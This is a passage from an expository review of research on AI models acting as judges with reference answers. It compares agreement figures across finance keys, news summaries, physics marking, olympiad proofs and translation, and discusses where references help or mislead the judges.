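The researchers tested whether judging with a key requires only matching text by having simple programs choose between the two answers. Some programs measured how many words and phrases each answer shared with the human key. Others used embedding models, which turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how close each answer's list was to the key's.

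| Method | Had the human key? | Kappa with the human markers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word overlap (three methods) | Yes | 0.15 to 0.28 |
| Embedding models (five) | Yes | 0.18 to 0.35 |
| Reward models (five) | No | 0.24 to 0.44 |

Reward models, which developers train to predict which answers people will prefer, did not see the key. The best of them still beat every program that saw it, but even the weakest AI judge with the human key beat all the reward models.

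In the lease example, similarity to the key is a poor guide to correctness, so the judge has to know which differences matter. A wrong answer with the expert's whole calculation, but with eight months instead of nine, would give $7,000 and share nearly every word with the key. A correct answer reached by calculating a monthly cost of $875 and multiplying it by nine would share fewer words.

An AI judge that cannot answer a question may be very good or fairly poor at comparing someone else's answer with the key. On the finance and mathematics questions they had got wrong, Llama 3.3 70B had a kappa of 0.92 with the human key and Qwen 2.5 7B only 0.63. Each model answered 46% of the finance questions correctly, but Llama was better at the mathematics questions, so the two were not equally able overall.

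Short factual answers are easier to compare. Badshah and Sajjad (2024), in *Reference-Guided Verdict*, gave three models the correct answers to questions from three collections and asked them to judge other models' replies. On trivia questions, kappa between a judge and the majority of three human markers reached 0.93. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the highest kappa they highlight for a single judge was 0.78. The human markers also disagreed more on TruthfulQA, where all three gave the same mark to 82% to 86% of replies, compared with 93% to 99% for the other two collections. Part of the difficulty is therefore deciding what counts as a match, even for people who have the answer.

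### Agreement with markers who held the same key

The kappas with a human key probably overstate how well the judges recognized correct work, because the human markers used the same key. Krumdick and colleagues told the markers to grade "as if the reference is correct", even if they noticed an error in it. The AI judges were also told that the reference was always correct. If a key was wrong, a judge and a human marker who both followed it would agree on the wrong grade.

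One of the published finance keys shows how this could happen. The question concerns a $407 million loan backed by assets worth $550,750,000, and asks for one $183,160,000 slice of the loan as a percentage of that value. The expert first subtracts $20,350,000, the part of the loan that the issuer must keep, from the value of the assets. This gives 34.53%. It isn't obvious why keeping part of a loan should reduce the value of the assets behind it. A model that divided by the full value would get 33.26%. Human markers and AI judges following the key would have to mark that answer wrong, whether or not the expert's method was right.

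The same key also contains two small slips. It gives the value of the assets as $550,744,248.99, which is not the figure in the question. In a follow-up question, where the expert does divide by the full value, the key gives 33.24% instead of 33.26%. Neither slip changes the answer to the nearest percent, but both remained after other analysts had checked every key.

A shared key probably doesn't explain all of the agreement. The judges who used GPT-4o's correct answers as references still reached a kappa of 0.61 with the human markers, who used a different text. But experts had approved those answers because the answers agreed with the human key, so the judges and markers could still share errors. A better test would have a separate group of experts mark the answers without seeing any key. Badshah and Sajjad's results have the same limitation, since their human markers also had the reference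 answers.

A second problem is that the researchers left out the answers on which the markers reached no clear verdict. The labels that Krumdick and colleagues released include an answer from GPT-4o about the difference between two types of pension plan. One marker called it correct and the other two were not sure. In practice, a judge can't drop such answers, and the study doesn't show how much a key would help with them.

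The study also had no non-expert human judges. It shows that a key can help an AI model judge answers to questions the model itself got wrong, but not how much the same key would help the manager.

### Newer judges

No published study appears to have repeated this comparison with newer judges. The 2026 revision of *No Free Labels* kept the original five. The researchers explain that adding models would require experts to mark a new set of answers, and that they preferred a variety of models to the most recent ones. However, new marking is needed only to find out which questions a new judge can answer. Without it, anyone could still give the judge the existing answers and human keys and compare its verdicts with the published ones.

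Lin and colleagues tested several newer models in 2025, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 and Mistral Medium 3, but the only references they supplied were the judges' own answers. In *S2J*, Sun and colleagues showed judges the correct answer but did not compare human-written keys with the judges' own answers.

A new test would probably also need harder questions. GPT-4o got about a third of the finance questions wrong, and today's best models probably miss far fewer. If a judge can answer nearly every question, it makes too few mistakes to show how much the key helps. Researchers would have to find questions that the new judges get wrong, and experts who can still answer them reliably.

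## Open-ended answers, where one exemplar stands for many

The lease question has one right figure. If the manager had instead asked for a short summary of the lease, many summaries would have been acceptable, and an expert's would be only one of them. A judge who compared the AI system's summary with the expert's would find differences even if both were good.

Two studies seem to disagree about whether a reference answer still helps in such cases, in large part because their judges had different tasks. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that references made weak AI judges better at choosing between two responses. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) found that a correct reference summary made a judge much worse at finding errors in news summaries.

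### Choosing the better of two responses

Shi and colleagues tested 11 open models as judges, all less capable than GPT-4o, on 1,385 pairs of responses from five datasets in which people had already chosen the better response. The tasks included conversation, rewriting, and summarizing a document as instructed. One dataset is designed to mislead judges. Its worse responses don't follow the instruction but may have a more engaging tone or neater formatting. GPT-4o wrote the reference answers, so the judges had a stronger model's answer rather than a human expert's.

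| What the judge received | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| A plain request to pick the better response | 72.3% |
| More detailed instructions, no reference | 73.7% |
| A reference, with little guidance on using it | 74.0% |
| A reference, with instructions to match it (RefMatch) | 77.7% |
| A reference, with instructions for using it (RefEval) | 79.1% |

Adding a reference alone gained less than two points. Under RefEval, the judge still picks the response that follows the instruction better, but it is told that the reference is correct and that facts, especially numbers, should be checked against it. The judge then works out why the reference succeeds and how close each response comes to it. Under RefMatch, the judge picks the response more similar to the reference. It has to identify the features that matter for the task and ignore shared words or formatting if a response doesn't do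 what the instruction asked.

Both prompts also discourage content that goes beyond the reference. This helps prevent padding, but it would also penalize true and relevant content that the reference left out.

The weakest judges gained the most, though not only from the reference. Llama 3 8B rose from 60.1% with the plain request to 72.3% with detailed instructions and 77.5% with RefEval. Llama 3.1 70B rose only from 85.2% to 85.9%. GPT-4o, judging with its own references, scored 87.6%, up from 86.9% with the plain request. As with the finance questions, a reference seems to help mainly when it contains something the judge lacks.

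To see whether better references could help strong judges too, a language-technology expert on the team edited 23 of GPT-4o's references for the trap dataset without seeing the responses. GPT-4o's accuracy on the whole dataset rose from 86.8% to 88.4%, or about five more pairs out of 319. But the researchers had picked those 23 because GPT-4o had misjudged them, so its score on those pairs could not fall. Three other judges gained 1.8 to 1.9 points, which is somewhat better evidence, although they probably found many of the same pairs difficult.

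Open-ended questions can have many good responses, but using several references to cover more of them helped only slightly. When judges decided separately with each of five models' references and then took a majority vote, average accuracy rose from 81.4% to 82.3%. The five models may have written rather similar answers, so that the extra references added little variety.

### Training on these judgments

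Shi and colleagues then used the method to train two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each model first learned to imitate DeepSeek-V3's answers to 60,000 instructions. It then wrote five new answers to each instruction and judged them in pairs. The researchers trained it to prefer its highest-rated answer to its lowest-rated one. They ran this second stage both with and without giving the model DeepSeek's answers as references for judging.

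The scores below come from AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two tests in which a GPT-4-class model compares the trained model's responses with GPT-4's. Higher scores are better.

| Training | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation only | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Then self-judging, no reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
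| Then self-judging with references | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| Then a separate reward model as judge | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

Adding references to self-judging raised scores by 2.3 to 5.6 points, even though the models had already been trained to imitate the same references. With references, self-judging matched or slightly beat training with a specialized reward model in three of the four comparisons and did slightly worse in the fourth. Rewarding the models for sharing words with the reference worked much less well.

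It is less clear that people would prefer the resulting models. AI judges did the scoring, and they give DeepSeek-V3 high scores of 84.8 on AlpacaEval and 94.9 on Arena-Hard. A model that learned to write more like DeepSeek would probably score better for that reason alone. References helped both models substantially with coding and mathematics. On creative tasks, where a good answer is less likely to resemble the reference, they helped Qwen less, but Llama still gained considerably.

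### A true sentence that the reference omits

Suppose a newspaper article reports that a town council voted 7 to 4 to close the Mill Street library in June because the roof needs $2 million in repairs. The article also says that the children's reading group will move to the town hall. An expert writes this reference summary: "The council voted to close the Mill Street library in June because of repair costs."

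An AI system's summary includes the sentence "The children's reading group will move to the town hall." This is true, but the reference doesn't mention the reading group, so a judge who has only the reference can't confirm it. Nor could the judge reject the false sentence "The children's reading group will shut down." Anyone with the article can tell which sentence is true. A judge with only the reference can catch only errors that conflict with it, such as a claim that the library will close in May.

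Good summaries of the same article often include different facts. If an article contains ten facts worth reporting and two writers each choose three at random, any fact in one summary has a 30% chance of appearing in the other. Real writers agree more than this about what matters, but a judge who treats every sentence without a match in the expert's summary as an error will still reject a lot of accurate work.

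### Finding errors in news summaries

Kumar and colleagues tested this with 310 news summaries, using 320 sentences that human annotators had marked as containing errors and 312 they had marked as correct. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, looked for errors with four different sets of material. It read each summary three times, and any error it reported at least once counted.

The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty sentences the judge flags and the share of correct sentences it leaves alone. A judge that flags everything scores (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5, the same as random guessing. The blind judge, which saw only the summary, scored only slightly higher. It flagged 93% of the faulty sentences but left alone only 20% of the correct ones, so its balanced accuracy was (0.93 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.565.

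| Material given with the summary | Faulty sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| Reference summary | 95% | 85% | 0.552 | 0.535 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 | 0.739 |
| Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 | 0.579 |

Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are faulty. Giving the judge the article raised precision by 0.195, but adding the reference erased 0.160 (82%) of that gain. The judge with both texts caught more errors than the judge with only the article, but it also raised more than twice as many false alarms. A judge with only the reference did no better than a judge with neither text.

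Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge relied on the reference because comparing two short summaries is easier than searching an article for the relevant passage. Their measurements fit this explanation but don't test it directly. The result held in two repeat runs, but it comes from one collection of summaries and one judge. A small language model decided which sentence each of the judge's complaints referred to, and no person checked those decisions. A stricter matching rule put the blind, reference-only and article-only judges in the same order as the original rule did.

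### When there is only one right answer

The same judge did much better with a reference when each question had a single correct answer. Kumar and colleagues used 500 questions, each with a correct answer and a false one. The judge's balanced accuracy was 0.645 with no supporting material, 0.852 with a passage containing the relevant facts, and 0.919 with the reference answer alone. Adding the reference to the passage raised balanced accuracy by about 0.05.

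Part of this advantage is automatic, because the correct answers under review repeated the reference. That made them easy to recognize, and the judge wrongly flagged only 4% of them. Catching false answers is a fairer test. The judge caught 88% of them with the reference and 85% with the passage, a much smaller difference than the overall scores suggest.

The judge without supporting material did better when it couldn't see the question either, scoring 0.790 instead of 0.645. It flagged 54% of the correct answers when it saw the question and 20% when it didn't. The researchers suspect that seeing the question led the judge to come up with its own answer and mark others against it. This would fit Krumdick and colleagues' finding that judges do worse when given their own wrong answers as references. However, the two prompts were also worded differently, which may have contributed to the gap.

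### Why the two studies differ

Penalizing true material that is missing from the reference does less harm when a judge chooses between two responses than when it flags individual sentences. If both responses contain such material, the judge will mark both down and can still choose the better one. Shi and colleagues also had judges score each response separately from 1 to 5, and the reference raised the 11 judges' average accuracy from 67.8% to 73.6%. But the researchers then compared the two scores, so a judge that was equally harsh to both responses would have been no less accurate.

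The pairs in their study also tended to have a clear winner. From the summarization dataset, they used only pairs on which all human annotators agreed. They left brainstorming and open questions out of another dataset, partly because those tasks were more subjective. A reference is more likely to help identify the better response when people agree which one is better.

The studies also differ in what else the judge could check against. Most of the weak judges in the first study had no text other than the reference. In the second, the judge already had the best possible evidence, the article, and the reference seems to have distracted the judge from it. But a reference can help even when the judge has the source. On the first study's summarization tasks, which came with source documents, RefEval still beat detailed instructions without a reference, by 74.5% to 71.0%.

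Better instructions might also reduce the false alarms. Kumar and colleagues changed the material in the prompt but kept the rest the same. Neither RefEval nor RefMatch would be suitable as written, because both discourage content that is missing from the reference. An obvious next test is to tell the judge to use the reference to understand the task and the article to check the facts.

In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in longer outputs, which averaged more than 9,000 tokens, or several thousand words. The table shows how often three of their judges agreed with expert verdicts, first without and then with reference material.

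| What the judge assessed | Qwen3-32B | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether a final answer was correct | 50% → 79% | 71% → 82% | 60% → 89% |
| Research reports | 39% → 33% | 36% → 51% | 44% → 41% |
| Content of scientific surveys | 62% → 71% | 33% → 23% | 78% → 74% |
| Insight in systematic reviews | 57% → 51% | 41% → 44% | 46% → 48% |

References helped all three judges when there was one correct answer. On the other tasks, they helped some judges and hurt others. Most of these tasks involved ranking or comparing documents, so a reference can mislead a judge even when the judge is choosing between pieces of work. On a second set of research reports, all in Chinese, references helped nearly all the judges, so they can be useful for long documents.

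### What a match proves and a mismatch doesn't

If a reference is correct, the parts of an answer that match it are correct too. In the library example, the judge can accept a sentence saying that the library will close in June, but can't infer from that match whether the rest of the summary is right. A sentence that contradicts the reference is wrong, but one that makes a claim missing from the reference could be right or wrong, and the judge needs other evidence to decide.

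Short factual questions have the same problem when the list of accepted answers is incomplete. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, examined 624 answers that an AI judge had marked against such lists. The judge wrongly accepted 5 answers and wrongly rejected 66, and most of the wrong rejections occurred where the list was incomplete.

The researchers found the same imbalance in a new sample of 998 answers from an existing dataset, which labelled each answer by whether it agreed with the references. People looked up the facts for 400 of them. The researchers estimated that about 30% of the answers labelled incorrect were factually correct, while only about 4% of those labelled correct were wrong.

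One question asked where in Australia the comedy character Dame Edna Everage comes from. The accepted answer was Moonee Ponds, a suburb of Melbourne, and the AI judge gave "Melbourne" no credit. Its instructions said not to treat an answer as false just because the evidence didn't mention it, so such a warning isn't always enough.

A judge can also fail an answer for not being specific enough. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal questions, two of the researchers used the official answers and the relevant legal documents to check an AI judge's verdicts on GPT-4o's answers. The judge had wrongly passed 0.9% of all the answers and wrongly failed 10.8%, including some that were consistent with the facts but lacked detail.

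A mismatch with the listed answers is weaker evidence of an error when the system being judged is better. Suppose a judge with an incomplete list of correct answers recognizes 80% of correct answers and never passes a wrong one. If a weak system answers 1,000 questions and gets 300 right, the judge rejects 60 correct answers and 700 wrong ones, so only 8% of the rejected answers are correct. If a strong system gets 900 right, the same judge, using the same list, rejects 180 correct answers and 100 wrong ones, so 64% of the rejected answers are correct.

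### Checking the mismatches

One solution is to accept answers that match the reference list and investigate the rest. Feng and colleagues built a grader called FactForm that does this with notes drawn from Wikipedia. It searches using only the question, so the answer under review can't influence which facts it finds. Compared with the best judge that had only the reference list, FactForm cut the average error on correct answers from 19.8% to 8.2% but raised it on wrong answers from 2.7% to 7.3%.

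The extra false accepts show why outside evidence also has to be used carefully. One question asked which number on the Beaufort wind scale means a gale, and the reference answer was 8. FactForm accepted "9" because a loosely worded note described a gale as 8 or 9. When the references are complete and current, it is hard to do better than matching answers against them.

When work is based on a source document, we can ask the judge to show evidence for each complaint. In a separate test with answers based on retrieved passages, Kumar and colleagues numbered the source sentences and required the judge to cite one for every error it reported. False complaints fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, and the share of real errors it caught fell by only half a percentage point. A judge who had to cite a sentence in the library article would find none that contradicts the reading group's move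 to the town hall.

Patterns in the rejected answers can also reveal gaps in a reference. While developing *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a test of knowledge about early reading, researchers noticed that many models kept giving the same valid synonym that was missing from the list of expected answers. Experts can use such agreement to decide which references to recheck first, though it doesn't prove that an answer is right.

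## Physics scripts and mathematical proofs marked with a worked solution

In physics and mathematics, a marker usually has to judge the working as well as the final answer. A student who sets up a problem correctly but makes an arithmetic error may deserve four marks out of five. A list of final answers doesn't help with such cases, so markers use a worked solution.

### The Durham study

Yeadon and colleagues at Durham University compared human marks for four kinds of physics work with marks from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1.

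- The 771 exam answers were for Durham questions whose solutions the university does not release. The people who set the questions marked them.
- The 1,151 curriculum answers were for British school exams and university textbooks. Most were worth one or two marks. Three people marked each answer with the reference solution in front of them.
- The 275 short essays, on topics such as interpretations of quantum mechanics, came in 55 scripts of five essays each. Five people marked every script.
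- The 1,400 plots came from 100 submissions for a laboratory course. Three people marked them.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote all the exam and curriculum answers, so these judges were much more capable than the systems they assessed. The essays and plots came from students and AI models.

The table gives results for the average of the five judges' marks. For the plots, it gives the range across the three judges that could read images.

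| Work | What the judges received | Average error (share of available marks) | Rank-order agreement (Spearman) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exam answers | No solution | 21.6% | 0.70 |
| Curriculum answers | No solution | 12.7% | 0.85 |
| Curriculum answers | Correct solution | 8.3% | 0.89 |
| Curriculum answers | False solution | 31.6% | 0.77 |
| Essays | No guidance | 13.4% | 0.09 |
| Essays | Guidance on content | 12.9% | −0.04 |
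| Essays | Guidance and five marked scripts | 3.2% | 0.03 |
| Plots | Description of the 0–5 scale | 6% to 10% | 0.84 to 0.91 |

The judges ranked the plots well without seeing an expert's plot. A good plot has visible features, such as labelled axes and sensible units, that a judge can check directly. The plots also varied a lot in quality, which makes ranking easier. Students' submissions averaged 64.3 marks out of 70 and the AI-generated ones 40.7.

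### What a correct solution changes

A correct solution reduced the error of all five judges. DeepSeek's fell the most, from 18.5% to 11.2%. On average, each human marker differed from the three markers' combined verdict by 5.1%. As with the finance keys, though, the human markers used the same solutions as the judges, which may inflate the agreement.

Without a solution, all five judges gave full marks to 13 answers that the human markers had given zero. One question asked for the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool 28 metres long, 8.5 metres wide and 1.8 metres deep. GPT-3.5's answer was about 4.2 million newtons, which is the force from the water alone. The textbook's answer is 28 million, because the air above the pool also presses down. When the judges had the solutions, the number of zero-mark answers that all five gave full marks fell from 13 to 2.

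The number of correct answers that all five judges rejected rose slightly, from 9 to 12. In a typical case, the question was how many yards longer a 100-metre soccer field is than a 100-yard football field. All five judges gave no marks for 9.361 yards, which the textbook rounds to 9.4. Judges with a worked solution know the expected answer, but not how far a response may differ from it.

### A false solution

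The researchers made false solutions by changing the correct ones, for example by doubling the main number, flipping a sign or moving the decimal point. Human markers had given full marks to 652 of the curriculum answers. When given a false solution, the judges took away between 29% and 60% of the marks for these answers, depending on the judge. On five questions worth several marks each, all five judges gave zero to a fully correct answer.

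Part of the error came from the judges' instructions, which were to compare each answer with the solution and be strict, but also to credit other methods that were clearly correct. Telling DeepSeek to reason step by step before marking reduced its error with a false solution from 36.9% to 25.3%. However, a DeepSeek model that reasons at length by default had an error of 39.1%, so more reasoning doesn't always help when the solution is false.

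The false solutions damaged the ranking much less. Suppose six of ten one-mark answers are right, and a false solution leads the judge to fail three of them. The judge also fails all four wrong answers. The average error is 30%, but no wrong answer ranks above a right one, and Spearman's correlation is still about 0.53.

This result is less reassuring than it sounds because each curriculum question had only one answer, so the ranking compared answers to different questions. If a judge used a false solution to choose among several answers to the same question, an answer with the same mistake could rank first.

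### Marked examples and essays

Without guidance, the judges marked the essays much more harshly than the human markers did, giving an average of 52.4 out of 100 compared with 66.3. Giving the judges the human markers' guidance, which listed course content and ideas an essay might include, raised their average only to 53.6.

The researchers then added five marked scripts to the prompt, chosen from the bottom to the top of the human ranking. The judges still ranked the scripts in an order that had almost nothing to do with the human order, although their marking seemed more accurate than people's. Their average mark rose to 64.0, and the error of their combined marks fell to 3.2, whereas two human markers typically differed by 6.8 marks.

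Marked examples can correct a judge's scale without improving how well the judge ranks the essays. If we multiply every mark given without examples by 0.39 and add 43.5, a mark of 40 becomes 59 and a mark of 65 becomes 69. The adjusted marks have almost the same average and spread as the marks given with examples, but the order of the essays does not change.

The examples also showed how narrow the range of human marks was. In the published prompt, the example from near the bottom of the range had an average mark of 12.2 out of 20, and the one from near the top had 14.2. If the average human marks follow a bell curve with this spread, a judge could give every script the same middle mark without reading any and be wrong by only about 2.4 marks out of 100, less than the judges' actual error of 3.2.

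The Durham examples came with marks but no reasons, and the prompt limited their use to showing what low, middle and high marks look like. Judges might learn more from examples with explanations, and human novices may learn from marked examples in ways that these models did not.

#### How unreliable the human marks were

The human markers barely agreed about which scripts were better. The average rank correlation between two markers was 0.054. The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in marks comes from real differences between scripts, was 0.035.

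Averaging several markers' scores reduces the noise, but five markers were too few here. By a standard formula, the reliability of their average is 5 × 0.035 / (1 + 4 × 0.035), or about 0.15. Even a judge who knew the true quality of every script could expect a correlation of only √0.15, or about 0.39, with that average. The near-zero rank-order agreement is therefore weak evidence that the judges are bad at assessing essays, but much stronger evidence that judges can have a low average error and still completely fail to match the human ranking.

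DeepSeek ranked the scripts consistently, but not by the qualities the human markers rewarded. When the researchers had it mark the scripts repeatedly, its rankings from different runs correlated with one another at more than 0.8. Their average correlation with the human ranking was 0.15 without guidance and −0.03 with it.

Yeadon and colleagues recommend checking whether people agree on the marks before using AI to mark a task. They also tested whether disagreement among the judges shows where a human should step in. On curriculum questions marked without a solution, the 20% of answers with the most disagreement contained 59% of the total error. On essays, selecting scripts by disagreement worked worse than selecting them at random.

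### Marking proofs from 0 to 7

Marking a proof takes more than an answer key, because a correct final answer can follow from bad reasoning. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, found that o3's accuracy on problems with a final answer fell by almost 30% when its proofs had to be correct too. Human experts marked over 5,000 AI-written proofs as correct or incorrect. When two experts marked the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time, which implies that each was wrong about 5% of the time. GPT-5 judged proofs with 90.8% accuracy, about as well as the experts.

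Partial credit is harder to award. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (October 2025), Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues published expert marks from 0 to 7 for 435 proofs. Three AI models had written the proofs for 145 problems from contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. Six AI judges marked them with no extra material, with a reference solution, with a marking scheme, or with both. A marking scheme lists the points to award for each step and deduct for each mistake. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the schemes from the reference solutions, and the experts rated about 85% of them as reasonable and of high quality.

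The table shows each judge's average error in points.

| Judge | No material | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

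The marking scheme helped every judge more than the reference solution did. A reference solution shows what a complete proof looks like, but not how many points a partial proof should earn.

Only o3 did best with both the reference solution and the marking scheme. The reference solution may have confused the other judges, but the instructions also changed. Judges with only the scheme had to follow it exactly, while judges with both could treat it as advice. When the researchers gave Gemini both and told it to follow the scheme strictly, its error fell from 1.34 to 1.23, about halfway to the 1.14 it achieved with the scheme alone.

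Unlike the marked essays, this material improved the judges' ranking as well as their scale. Each problem had three proofs, and the researchers compared each judge's ordering of them with the experts' using Kendall's tau, which is roughly the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. With both kinds of material, tau rose from 0.44 to 0.50 for o3, from 0.40 to 0.53 for GPT-5 and from 0.10 to 0.43 for DeepSeek-R1. A marking scheme lists the steps that separate a better proof from a worse one, which a bare mark on another script does not.

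A judge still needs enough skill to use the material. Llama 3.1 70B had an average error of 3.9 points with neither aid and 3.2 with both, and nearly all of the remaining error came from marking too high. Llama 3.3 70B, a slightly newer model of the same size, was excellent at comparing finance and mathematics answers with a key, but deciding whether a proof establishes a step is a much harder comparison.

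### Fluent but flawed proofs

Without the worked solution or the marking scheme, o3 gave weak proofs (those that deserved 0 to 2 points) an average of 1.7 points too many. It gave strong proofs 0.8 points less than it did when it had both. It had trouble judging how much progress a proof had made, so its marks for weak and strong proofs were too close together.

Ma and colleagues examined the 20 proofs on which o3's marks with and without the material differed most. Of these proofs, 80% were presented in a sophisticated way but had a fundamental logical error. One proof, for a problem from the 2022 Putnam competition for undergraduates, relied on an inequality that fails for some of the numbers involved. Without the material, o3 called the proof "essentially correct" and gave it 7. With the material, it found the error and gave the proof 1.

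A marking scheme can also make a bad proof look good. The study's best system, ProofGrader, gives o3 both kinds of material and takes the median of five marks. Its average error was 0.93 points. It marked 10.8% of the proofs more than one point too high and 12.2% more than one point too low. Some of the overmarked proofs closely matched the marking scheme's structure but had a false central claim.

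These results may overstate the judges' accuracy, because the experts had used the same marking schemes as the judges. When the researchers gave o3 newly generated schemes instead, its average error rose from 0.96 to between 1.16 and 1.20. The experts could also look at an AI-written assessment of each proof before marking it.

ProofGrader was nevertheless good at choosing among proofs. In a separate test, o3 wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 problems. The proofs ProofGrader picked received an average of 4.14 points from experts, compared with 4.62 for the best proofs available. A judge that could only label proofs correct or incorrect picked proofs that averaged 2.48, because it had no way to choose among those it marked correct.

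### Olympiad proofs with planted errors

A test from October 2026 gave less favorable results for the judges. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors, such as gaps in the logic and misapplied theorems, in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Experts marked the resulting 48 proofs from 0 to 7. The study tested 20 models, counting versions with and without extended reasoning separately.

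Its main measure is a weighted form of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Agreement between two experts was 0.76. The researchers take their minimum for acceptable automated marking, 0.70, from educational testing. No model reached 0.70, even with a reference solution and marking scheme, and the highest score without them was 0.53.

The table gives average results from repeated attempts by seven of the models. In each column, the first figure is without the expert material and the second is with it.

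| Judge | Weighted kappa | Average error (points) | Rank-order agreement (Kendall) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning | 0.40 → 0.63 | 2.15 → 1.38 | 0.36 → 0.54 |
| GPT-5 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 1.66 → 1.51 | 0.35 → 0.52 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.37 → 0.47 | 2.06 → 1.62 | 0.38 → 0.46 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.46 → 0.42 | 1.77 → 1.92 | 0.34 → 0.44 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.45 → 0.29 | 1.70 → 2.28 | 0.35 → 0.32 |
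| Kimi K2.5 | 0.37 → 0.28 | 1.88 → 2.23 | 0.32 → 0.33 |
| GPT-4o | 0.04 → 0.06 | 2.14 → 3.10 | 0.03 → 0.18 |

The material helped the first three judges but increased the error of the other four, which then marked much too generously. Ospanov and colleagues found that smaller models often couldn't follow the reference solution and made things up instead. The design of the faulty proofs probably contributed too, because each began as the reference solution and would look very similar to it in a loose comparison.

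With the material, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o became better at ranking the proofs and worse at choosing the right mark, which is the reverse of the essay results.

With the expert material, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's kappa rose from 0.23 to 0.63 when it could reason at length. The newest judges tested date from April 2026, so today's strongest models may do better.

The researchers also developed a method that resembles a debate in which one model plays every part. The model writes a defence of each of the eight possible marks, then rates how fair each defence is, spending more attempts on the promising ones. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's kappa from 0.46, its best with ordinary majority voting, to 0.63, and Qwen3.5-27B's from 0.41 to 0.57. The method needs a reference solution and marking scheme, and none of the four models tested reached 0.70 with it.

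### Valid proofs that take another route

A proof can be correct without resembling the reference. Ma and colleagues told their experts to use the marking scheme as a detailed guide rather than a checklist. In their standard prompt, they told AI judges that the reference is not necessarily the only valid solution. If a proof uses another valid method, the judge should match each step to the part of the scheme with the same logical role and award the same points. It should not deduct points for missing steps that the method doesn't need.

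There is only indirect evidence that judges can correctly credit proofs that use a different method from the reference. Ma and colleagues compared the flexible prompt with one that required judges to follow the scheme strictly, but they did not score proofs by other methods separately. The strict prompt increased o3's average error from 0.96 to 1.10 and made it mark too low, as we would expect if o3 had been crediting other methods correctly. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, the strict prompt reduced the error by about 0.1 points, mainly by making their marks less generous. But all three judges ranked the proofs less accurately under the strict prompt. Ospanov and colleagues' test provides no evidence on this question because all its proofs are altered versions of the reference.

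Marking schemes can favour the method used in the reference solution. The experts noticed that AI-written schemes usually gave partial credit for steps in the official solution. On one olympiad problem, the official scheme instead gave credit based on how strong a result the student had proved, so progress by any method could earn marks.

#### A proof by coordinates

The first problem of the 2023 USA Mathematical Olympiad shows what the judge has to do. In an acute triangle ABC, M is the midpoint of BC, and P is the foot of the perpendicular from C to the line AM. The circle through A, B and P meets the line BC again at Q, and N is the midpoint of AQ. Contestants must prove that N is equally far from B and C.

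One geometric solution starts with the perpendicular from A to BC, which meets BC at D, and shows that M is halfway between D and Q. The line MN is then parallel to AD, so it crosses BC at a right angle at BC's midpoint, and every point on it is equally far from B and C.

A proof by coordinates can avoid D entirely:

1. Put M at (0, 0), B at (−1, 0), C at (1, 0) and A at (a, h).
2. Because CP is perpendicular to AM, the product MA × MP equals the dot product of (a, h) and (1, 0), which is a. (The product is negative if A and P are on opposite sides of M.)
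3. The circle crosses one line through M at A and P, and another at B and Q. A standard theorem says that MB × MQ must then also equal a. Since B is at −1, Q is at (−a, 0).
4. N is halfway between (a, h) and (−a, 0), at (0, h/2). It is directly above M, so it is equally far from B and C.

Suppose the marking scheme gives four points for showing that M is halfway between D and Q, but the proof never mentions D. A judge who looks for D may withhold all four points unless they understand the argument well enough to see that D would be at (a, 0), so finding Q at (−a, 0) establishes the same fact.

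o3 wrote a valid coordinate proof for this problem but mislabeled one point. ProofGrader treated all the later claims about angles and points on a line as unjustified, and marked the proof far too low. When a proof follows the reference, a judge can correct a wrong label by looking at the matching step, but when it takes a different route, the judge has to understand the argument well enough to work out what the label should have been.

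## Translations rated by people who cannot read the original

Good translations of the same sentence nearly always differ, whereas Olympiad proofs only sometimes take a different route from the worked solution. A judge who compares translations with a professional's therefore has to recognize valid alternatives all the time. Researchers have also tested expert references on human judges for longer in translation than in any other field.

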